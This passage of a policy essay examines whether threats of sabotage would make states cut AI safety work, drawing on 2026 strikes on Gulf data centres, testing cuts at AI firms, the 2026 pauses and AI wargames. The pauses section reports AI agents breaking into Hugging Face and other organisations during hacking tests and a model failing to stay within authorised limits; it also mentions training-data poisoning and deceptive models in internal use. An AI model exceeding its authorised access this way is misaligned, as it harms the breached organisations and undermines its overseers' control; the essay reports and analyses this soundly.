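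The same kind of accident kept happening even inside the plant. After Karatygin's in 1953, Mayak had further uncontrolled chain reactions in 1957, 1958, 1960, 1961 and 1968, which killed at least six people. American laboratories also had fatal accidents of this kind, so secrecy can't fully explain them. To spare the Techa, Mayak's managers had also begun to pour waste into Lake Karachay, a shallow bog on the site. A drought in 1967 exposed its bed, and the wind spread radioactive dust over land that the 1957 explosion had already contaminated.

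Outside scrutiny changed little until outsiders had independent evidence. Brown told the Carnegie Council that she had found one whistleblower among the 40,000 to 50,000 people who worked at such plants over four decades, a KGB agent who reported the exposure of people living downwind of Mayak. In the United States, a free press and an elected Congress also failed to expose Hanford's releases for about forty years. The Castle Bravo fallout became public within weeks because the Lucky Dragon sailed home to Japan, where the American military did not control the doctors or newspapers. American officials then greatly enlarged the danger zone for the remaining tests, and later protests helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere.

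At Mayak, that kind of evidence emerged only when the secrecy ended. Russian and foreign researchers have jointly studied the workers and villagers for about thirty years. Officials had also sent schoolchildren to demolish contaminated houses, and in 2003, when about fifty of them were still alive, a court in the plant's town ruled in their favour.

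## Attacks on data centres in 2026 and the responses to them

Osirak, Natanz and Mayak were nuclear sites, so they provide only indirect evidence about attacks on AI projects. The first direct evidence about attacks on data centres comes from the Gulf, where Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities on 1 March 2026, the day after Israel and the United States began bombing Iran.

### The strikes on Amazon

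On 2 March, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, announced that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS blamed damage at a third site, in Bahrain, on "a drone strike in close proximity", according to SpaceWar's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026), though some later accounts mention debris from a downed drone instead. In either case, the damage in Bahrain was probably deliberate, since Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the strikes and said they had targeted the site because Amazon supported the US military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*.

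The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the company's guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. AWS protects itself against losing a building mainly by having spare ones. It divides each region into at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other, so that when one fails the others take over its work. This is a good defence against a fire or a power cut, but an enemy who can reach one zone can usually reach the rest. Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* reported that two of the three zones in the UAE were badly impaired and that the extra traffic strained the third.

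AWS was still assessing the damage six months later. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, described the whole Bahrain region as effectively offline. In March AWS had reported damage to only one zone in Bahrain, but by September it was reporting damage to several. Either AWS underestimated the damage at first or later attacks added to it. AWS does not expect to have more news for its Bahrain customers until early 2027, about ten months after the strike.

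Amazon's customers moved elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney think a sabotaged AI project could, but nobody rebuilt the damaged sites quickly. However, engineers were working in a country still under threat of attack, and Amazon, with data centres in 39 regions, may have had a less urgent need to repair one than a state whose leading AI project depended on it.

The strikes are only indirect evidence about MAIM. The sites mainly ran ordinary cloud services, including banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, and no account of the attack mentions a frontier model in training there. The closest link to advanced AI is that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. Iran was attacking a supplier to its enemy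 in an ongoing war, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran's next threats targeted AI more directly. In March the Guards named 17 American companies as possible targets, including Google, Meta and Apple, along with G42, an Emirati AI company, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. G42 leads the construction of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that is planned to draw 5 gigawatts. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI and other American partners.

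On 3 April an Iranian military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities in a video that singled out Stargate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens complete and utter annihilation of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026). Iran would carry out the threat if the United States or Israel attacked its power facilities, according to Tech Newsday's *Iran threatens AI data centres amid escalating infrastructure conflict* (2026).

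This condition makes the Stargate threat very different from the one in MAIM. The threat depended on what Washington did to Iranian power stations, so OpenAI and the UAE could not remove it by slowing down, testing more carefully or agreeing to inspections. Hurrying would not have helped either, since a finished data centre is as easy to hit as a half-built one. The threat gave them a reason to harden or disperse the campus, or build elsewhere, but little reason to change how they developed AI.

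Iran did not strike Stargate. It is impossible to say whether the threat deterred an attack on Iran's power stations, because a ceasefire was in place within a week, as Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) noted.

Iran renewed the threat in the autumn, after a further ceasefire agreement in June had collapsed. In October Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned of attacks on "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if intense fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure* quotes him as saying that Iran had not yet listed such facilities as targets. The Guards, however, had already named the companies that own them. In late November he told CNN that Iran could strike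 American data centres under construction and start a crisis worse than that of 1929. He named no site and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

Rezaei threatened the data centres to deter the United States from restarting the war. Abecassis discusses threatening other assets to stop an AI project, whereas Iran threatened AI sites to influence a decision about something else. A government protecting its AI project therefore has to worry about any dispute with an armed neighbour, as well as disputes about AI.

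### Companies and insurers

After the March strikes, AWS advised its customers to move their work out of the Middle East. The UAE generally has strict rules about where domestic companies keep their data, but it let some of them send it abroad. In September more than 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored five in each place, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Customers with copies elsewhere could keep working, but those whose data existed only in the ruined zones lost it.

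Companies mostly kept building in the Gulf. Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft's 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi was under construction. The companies were betting that the war would end, and the region still offered a great deal of capital. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz and said that "if you hit two, you scare the others off". By the autumn the attacks had not scared companies off, at least not those that had already committed to building there.

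OpenAI's position is less clear. It had planned to take 20% of the Abu Dhabi campus but still had not signed a lease in September, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, though the company described "good progress". In November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). These agreements are not a lease, but OpenAI would have had little reason to sign them if it were leaving the Gulf.

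Insurers reacted faster. Standard commercial policies do not usually cover war, and many Gulf businesses had dropped their separate war cover in the quiet years. A month into the war, war cover for property in the Gulf typically cost 6% to 8% of the property's value, compared with well under 1% in peacetime, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. At those rates, insuring all of Stargate UAE would cost $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion. The prices data-centre owners paid are not public.

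That price also gives a crude estimate of the attack hazard. If 7% is an annual premium and the insurer expects only to break even, the implied chance of losing the whole property is about 0.6% a month. In the simple model of a threatened project, a hazard of that size would cut safety work from 18 months to about 16. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, which makes the estimate too high. But the 7% is an average that covers hotels and offices as well as data centres that Iran has named, so the estimate may be too low for those data centres. The hazard could be far lower for a state that isn't at war with its rival, until its project came close to superintelligence.

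### The Emirati campus

The UAE is the closest thing in this episode to a targeted state, and its planners began reviewing the AI campus soon after the first missiles landed. In September Reuters reported, from six unnamed sources, that the UAE would probably replace the planned 26-square-kilometre campus with a network of data centres across the country. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* describes the other measures under discussion:

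- drone and missile interceptors, and equipment to jam drones' signals
- blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling
- underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's

The first phase would continue at its existing site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

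Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presented the redesign as a victory for Iran and stated as fact that military data would go into disused mines and mountain vaults. Reuters had reported only that officials were considering the mountains, and had mentioned mines only as something other countries use. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quoted an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying that work on Stargate had "never stopped", and reported that its first 200 megawatts were almost finished by October.

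So the UAE hardened its data centres and planned to disperse them, and nobody has reported that it rushed. Its government, which is rich, was at least willing to consider building underground, though Hendrycks and colleagues expect the expense to deter states. But it was considering this for only part of the campus, and the mountains are in the north and north-east of the country, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

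None of the coverage mentions AI safety work being cut, postponed or moved because of the attacks. This is only weak evidence that safety did not suffer, because reporters were asking about buildings, power, money and insurance, and the people who test frontier models mostly work for companies thousands of kilometres away. The one safeguard the authorities are known to have relaxed was the rule about keeping data in the country, which protects privacy and national control and has little to do with AI safety. The loss of a cloud region is also a poor guide to how an attack that interrupted a training run would affect testing.

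### How visible the largest sites are

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia, an American national laboratory. In the model, two competing nations each build up the computing power, electricity, water, data and skilled workers needed for advanced AI, and each can try to degrade the other's supply. The attacker might use missiles, hackers, trade restrictions or propaganda that stirs up local opposition to data centres.

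The researchers estimated the power, water and floor space of eleven frontier data centres in the United States and China. Project Rainier, the site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, or nearly 15,000 cabinets at the model's standard 32 processors per cabinet. It uses an estimated 751 megawatts of power and 458,000 litres of cooling water, though the article doesn't say over what period the water is used. OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts.

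Many of Amazon's customers could move a banking app to another region because ordinary servers there had room for it. A threatened AI project could not do the same. Racks of AI chips use between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, so older data centres cannot take them without being rebuilt. A state that wanted a backup site for a large training run would have to build it in advance.

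Dispersal would not hide the Emirati project either. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). If it were divided equally among five sites, each would still need a gigawatt, more than Project Rainier draws. No single strike could then destroy the whole project, but an enemy could probably find every site.

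Iran had already found the first part of Stargate UAE. The site's location was not public when the April video showed a map of it with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. This supports MAIM's assumption that rivals can locate large data centres, but not that they can tell what the chips are computing.

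The Maryland and Sandia model is qualitative, so it cannot predict how well an attack would work. It maps how the resources affect one another but does not simulate them with numbers. Some of its values are assumptions, such as that a new generation of AI capability takes five frontier models. The researchers, who plan a quantitative version, call the model's forecasts notional.

### Sabotage of AI training

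No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI training. The Maryland and Sandia researchers leave that possibility, and sabotage of the chip supply, for later work. They take training sabotage seriously because of a finding about poisoning, which means slipping corrupted examples into a model's training data. An attacker needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples however large the training set is, so a bigger model is not much harder to poison.

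The absence of known cases of covert sabotage is not very reassuring. A poisoned data set might leave only a model that behaves oddly, whereas a drone attack leaves a burnt building and a claim of responsibility. Hackers can also disrupt a data centre's cooling and power controls with much less evidence of who did it. The Gulf attacks therefore show the kind of sabotage that is easiest to see, and "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, expects states to try the other kinds first.

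## Which safety work AI developers cut when short of time

No reports have emerged of AI developers dropping safety tests because of the Gulf attacks, and nobody has yet documented an AI project working to a deadline set by an enemy. The closest observable case is commercial competition. A company that expects a rival to release a better model first has a reason to hurry, as does a state that expects an attack. Since 2024, outsiders have been able to get some idea of which safety work companies cut from employees, journalists and the companies' own policies.

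The comparison is imperfect because a company hurrying to release a model mostly cuts tests that protect the public from a faulty or misused product. A state racing to invulnerability is hurrying to finish a model that people outside the project may never use, so tests for misalignment matter most.

### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model could help cause a catastrophe and what safeguards the model needs. Leaders had already set the launch date, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal in July 2024. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing had begun.

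OpenAI denied it had cut corners. A member of the team responsible told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he conceded the timing was tight and said the company was rethinking its approach. To prepare for the rush, his team had held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested.

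So the company used money and planning to make up for some of the lost time, but it could not do the same for the people who had to interpret the results. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reads the test results and advises leaders on whether to add safeguards, that it would have little time to analyse them. The testers probably ran every planned test but had less time to think about and investigate surprising results. Employees expected the model to pass, and the Post described no harm that longer testing would have prevented.

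Outside testers did better, as OpenAI did not shut them out to save time. It gave more than 100 of them access to GPT-4o from early March until late June 2024, according to the *GPT-4o system card*, its safety report on the model. They started about two months before the launch and finished about six weeks after it, so anything they found in June came too late to affect the launch itself. OpenAI held back some audio and video features at first so that safety work on them could continue.

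OpenAI's long-term safety research suffered more visibly. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to prevent existential risks from much more advanced AI. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other parts of the company. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But the team might have broken up even without a race, because Sutskever had voted the previous November to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had been absent since Altman's return.

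### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI now gave its testers only days to assess new models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reported that they had previously had months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the testing had also become less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing the risks it found. All three articles are based on the same investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence, but it is fairly good evidence because it agrees with what other employees had told the Post a year earlier.

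GPT-4 may be an unfair baseline. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI wrote that it now improved its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had built automated tests to keep up, and experts still examined some questions in depth. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor needs less testing than a new one, and a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks.

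Automation works best for dangers that already have a test. Slow studies are harder to preserve when time is short. Anthropic (2026) says it supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' knowledge of biology was. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A race can therefore make a slow study nearly useless even if nobody cancels it.

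More frequent testing isn't always better. Anthropic's first safety policy required a comprehensive assessment at least every three months. The company extended the interval to six months in 2024 because repeated evaluations were taking time its teams could have spent testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. The number of days or tests is therefore a rough guide to a developer's safety work, and a developer under pressure could keep its numbers up while the work got worse.

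There is less evidence on whether companies test the version they release. Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a summary of the Financial Times story on a personal website, notes that OpenAI often tested earlier versions. The company told the newspaper that these were practically the same as the final ones. Outsiders cannot check whether this is true, and late training can change how a model behaves.

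### A late report from Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Critics said the short report it published about three weeks later lacked detail. In 2023, Google and other developers had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models.

Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. If that is true, the company delayed only the report on the tests. A report is easy to postpone because the product works without it and few customers will notice. The delay hurts outside researchers, who cannot look for mistakes in tests they have not seen. For three weeks, they also couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model badly or was only late in publishing its report.

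### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies can also save time by changing the rules that would slow them down. OpenAI's 2025 framework added a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still focused on the clause because it made one company's caution depend on another's.

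A company can also dispute what its rules require. In February 2026 safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for a model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case, according to Fortune (2026). The safeguards are meant to catch a deceptive model during large-scale use inside the company, so this case is closer to what might go wrong in a threatened state's project than a shortened release test is.

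Anthropic went furthest, though it was also the most open about its reasons. In February 2026 it dropped a promise, implied by its policy since 2023, to stop developing and releasing models if it could not make them acceptably safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

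Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and is clearly ahead. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. The second is when all its serious competitors can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety matches theirs. It makes no promise to delay in a close race against even one careless rival, when a delay would hurt it most. The July 2026 version of the policy still included these commitments.

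Williams and Freund, who analysed the new policy for the research institute GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, reacted unfavourably at first but came to a fairly favourable view of it. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that the old promise had always contained an escape clause in case a rival failed to match it. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or a pause.

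Anthropic weakened its commitment to future protections, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. That standard is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic justified the change by citing a danger that it says "has not yet arisen". It expected competitors to force the choice on it and changed the rules beforehand. If governments behave the same way, a sabotage threat could lead them to weaken a project's rules long before any attack, or even without one.

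### Schedule pressure at NASA

Other industries have worked under pressure for longer and have had official inquiries that could question everyone involved. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a piece of foam had struck the wing soon after launch and made a hole in it. Its report also covered the schedule. NASA had committed to launching a major part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date.

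Foam had hit another shuttle's booster in October 2002. Managers put the problem in a category that allowed flights to continue before anyone had solved it, and the deadline for explaining it slipped until after Columbia was due to land. Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The board concluded that managers had worried more about the foam strike delaying the schedule than about the damage it might do to the shuttle.

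Marshal Nedelin openly overrode the rules to meet his deadline at Baikonur. NASA managers avoided having to do that by reclassifying a warning that stood in their way, and they had a reasonable excuse, because shuttles had survived many foam strikes. AI developers' disputes over whether a model has crossed a threshold could go wrong in a similar way. The evidence is usually ambiguous, as Anthropic found with biology, so people in a hurry can choose the interpretation that suits them.

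The Columbia case cannot show how much of the error was due to the schedule. The board also blamed budget cuts and years of getting used to foam damage. Because it was explaining a disaster, it had no reason to study the flights on which managers were just as rushed and nothing went wrong.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers have also slowed down. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, at which a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer", but "hopefully not too long", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI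 pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described a broader pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Meanwhile, staff strengthened their research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

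In September OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most advanced models to focus on safety. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later said that this put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the decision was harder because they did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. At the end of the month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

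In August, after its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted external tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to build computing systems that better protect model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models.

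Anthropic slowed down nine months after it stopped promising to pause. OpenAI's August pause followed its written framework, which committed it to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out safeguards. A promise to pause may make a pause more likely, but Anthropic's case shows that a company can slow down without such a promise in place.

Safety work continued while the companies were racing. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could get past its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. It reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic judged its own success, but a specific goal with a public deadline seems to have been harder to neglect than a vague one.

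### What made it possible to slow down

The developers had evidence that was hard to dismiss. Within about two weeks OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Meta then disclosed a similar incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic described its six-week delay as a precaution, but neither company had slowed down in this way before the incidents.

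The rivals were also in similar trouble at the same time, so each risked less by slowing down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories, although agreement would be difficult. The US government did not punish the first delay. OpenAI had told the administration about it in advance, a White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

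Financial pressure was weaker than it might have been. By September demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that is already turning customers away loses fewer sales by delaying its next model, and it may even welcome the spare chips. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay, though it had been listed on the stock market for only 11 days. One day's trading proves little, but investors did not treat six weeks of safety work as a disaster.

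The delays were also short. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, five weeks after it first announced that it was slowing work on the model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Both descriptions fit the record since February.

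Amodei also rejects stopping altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He is willing to lose some ground to an American competitor but not to fall behind a hostile government. Fear of a foreign rival already limits how far one of the more cautious developers will slow down, even though no one has threatened its data centres.

### What gives way first

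The following order is a judgement based on a handful of cases. Most involve OpenAI, whose employees have talked to journalists more than employees of other companies have, so those companies may have cut different safety work.

1. Time to study test results and follow up surprises. Two newspaper investigations a year apart support this, and OpenAI partly conceded the first.
2. Public reports. The evidence is one clear case at Google, but a report is the cheapest thing to postpone.
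3. Promises about future safeguards, including promises to pause. Two companies loosened theirs before a rival had forced them to.
4. Slow research with no product attached. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, though for mixed reasons, and Anthropic moved staff towards safety in 2026.
5. Testing of the exact version released. The one report of this is thin, and the company disputes that it mattered.
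6. Outside testers' access. OpenAI kept it in 2024, and in none of these cases did a developer shut testers out to save time.

No developer in these cases is reported to have skipped its safety tests entirely. Developers kept the tests because they were on a list that someone had to sign off, while the unplanned work around them was easier to cut back.

### How a threat of attack would differ

A threat of attack would give developers a much stronger motive to hurry. Anthropic's six-week delay cost it money, which it can earn back. At the 3% monthly risk of attack in the earlier model of a threatened project, the same delay would add about a 4% chance of losing the project. Developers would have the most reason to cut the 14-day wait before a new AI helps to build the next one. At the 15% monthly risk used earlier for a project's final stage, each wait would carry a 7% chance of attack, and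 five waits during an intelligence recursion would carry a combined chance of about 30%.

A threatened project would also attract less publicity. The public learned about the GPT-4o tests because employees talked, and the pauses of 2026 followed breaches that the companies had disclosed. A state that hid its project would avoid most of this public pressure and lose its outside reviewers. It would also struggle to learn whether its rival was slowing down too. Altman and Brockman complained of the same difficulty with other companies, even though those companies publish safety policies and employees move between them.

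Companies test their models partly because a model that misbehaves in public drives users away. A secret state project might have no customers, and so would lack this reason to test. But it would also have no public launch to rush for. Much of the haste over GPT-4o came from a launch date that executives chose. A government that did not need to sell its model could give testers longer than a week, provided they could work somewhere the enemy could not reach.

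## What tabletop games show about sabotage between AI rivals

Several research groups have asked people to act out a contest between states that can attack each other's AI projects. *Tabletop exercises*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as informal meetings, usually with a facilitator, in which an emergency team talks through who would do what in a crisis. The AI versions are closer to wargames. Each player or team plays a government or a company and chooses actions turn by turn, and a game master decides the results.

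### What a game can reveal

A strategist who writes about MAIM alone has to imagine both sides, whereas in a game another person plays the rival and tries to win. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong argues that a good game leads players to insights they had not thought of. She cites Schelling, who ran wargames at RAND and observed that even a rigorous thinker cannot list the things that would never occur to them.

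Games can also show how a spiral starts, because each team sees only part of what the others are doing and has to guess the rest. They cannot show how likely any of it is. A writer for the defence site War on the Rocks explains that wargames are not predictive models and do not produce statistically significant forecasts. If players bomb a data centre in three games out of ten, that shows only that some people, given those roles and rules, thought bombing was a good move, not that the chance of a real attack is 30%. Players may also be more willing to start a war because they don't have to live with the consequences.

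### RAND's Breakwater

Breakwater, a game that a RAND team had begun playing by April 2026, deals with sabotage between the United States and China. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that either country might attack parts of the other's AI ecosystem to secure a lead or keep its rival from reaching AGI first. The attacker could use military force, cyber warfare or other means outside normal peacetime statecraft.

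The designers want to learn when competitors would resort to such attacks, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. They describe their findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses. They don't directly ask whether a player who fears an attack would shorten safety tests. Their question about beliefs comes closest, because a state that expects superintelligence within months has more reason to hurry than one that expects it in ten years.

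*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in an earlier RAND exercise, participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had to respond to AGI, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Participants who believed that whoever built AGI first would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes.

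Those participants were willing to give up deliberation in government, not tests on a model, but their reasoning resembles that of a state racing to become invulnerable. The belief that AGI will reward the first country to build it may not have caused the aggression, because someone who already favours a forceful policy may be quicker to believe this.

### Intelligence Rising

The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed to help decision-makers test their assumptions about AI. The *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists five versions, including a board game and an online role-playing game. Players typically form four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as the United States and China.

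*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They found that races between teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Supply chain disruptions slowed AI development but did not stop it. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers noticed that companies tended to emphasise safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI.

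The companies' behaviour suggests that a sabotage threat might reduce safety work less than its critics fear, because ordinary competition would already have cut some of it. The military action supports the forecast in MAIM that a lagging state would attack a leader. But in those games the leader carried on until its rival attacked, so the possibility of an attack had not restrained it enough. As with the nuclear programmes, threats that worked may have left no trace in the record.

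Some of the danger in these games comes from the rules. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That escalation is plausible, but the moderator raised the odds before the Chinese team had decided anything.

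The people who reported these patterns also ran the games, partly to make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so they had little reason to design a race that usually ended well. Players' experience with the game may also affect the results. In one session with only five players, the person playing China had played before and began by putting large amounts of resources into secret moves. Players may learn the value of concealment with experience, or this person may just like to play that way.

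### The AI 2027 exercises

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an American company and a Chinese rival racing through an intelligence recursion. The group also runs exercises based on it. Abecassis's remark that he had yet to see sabotage halt AI development comes from these games and from one he calls Superintelligence Rising, which may be Intelligence Rising under another name. In his essay for MIRI, he reported that the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. Missile strikes had not stopped them either, though he acknowledged that his sample was limited.

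Ten games without a halt would be weak evidence that halts are rare. Even if sabotage halted development in a quarter of all games, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no halts in ten.

The game master's rulings matter more than the number of games. In an invented example, a project has 24 months of work left and its rival attacks successfully every six months. If the game master rules that each attack destroys three months of progress, the project runs at half speed and takes about 48 months. If each attack destroys six months of progress, the project never finishes. Whether sabotage slows a project or halts it in a game can therefore depend on one untested judgement. The Gulf strikes mainly hit ordinary cloud services, so they don't settle how much progress an attack on an AI project would destroy.

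The scenario itself may also influence the game master. In the written version of AI 2027, American cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage to the Chinese project, because China has already cut its main computing site off from outside networks. One player complained that the results of creative strategies depended on how much time the game master had to improvise a ruling. Other rulings have favoured the attacker, as in one AI wargame where conventional missile strikes on data centres removed much of the world's computing power.

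Abecassis's observations count against MAIM as a deterrent, since each side could expect sabotage and neither stopped. Both projects took longer, but whether the extra months made them safer depends on how the players used them, and Abecassis does not mention safety work. A developer under constant covert attack might use the delay for testing, but it might also have to spend time working out whether each odd result came from a saboteur, a bug or a misaligned model.

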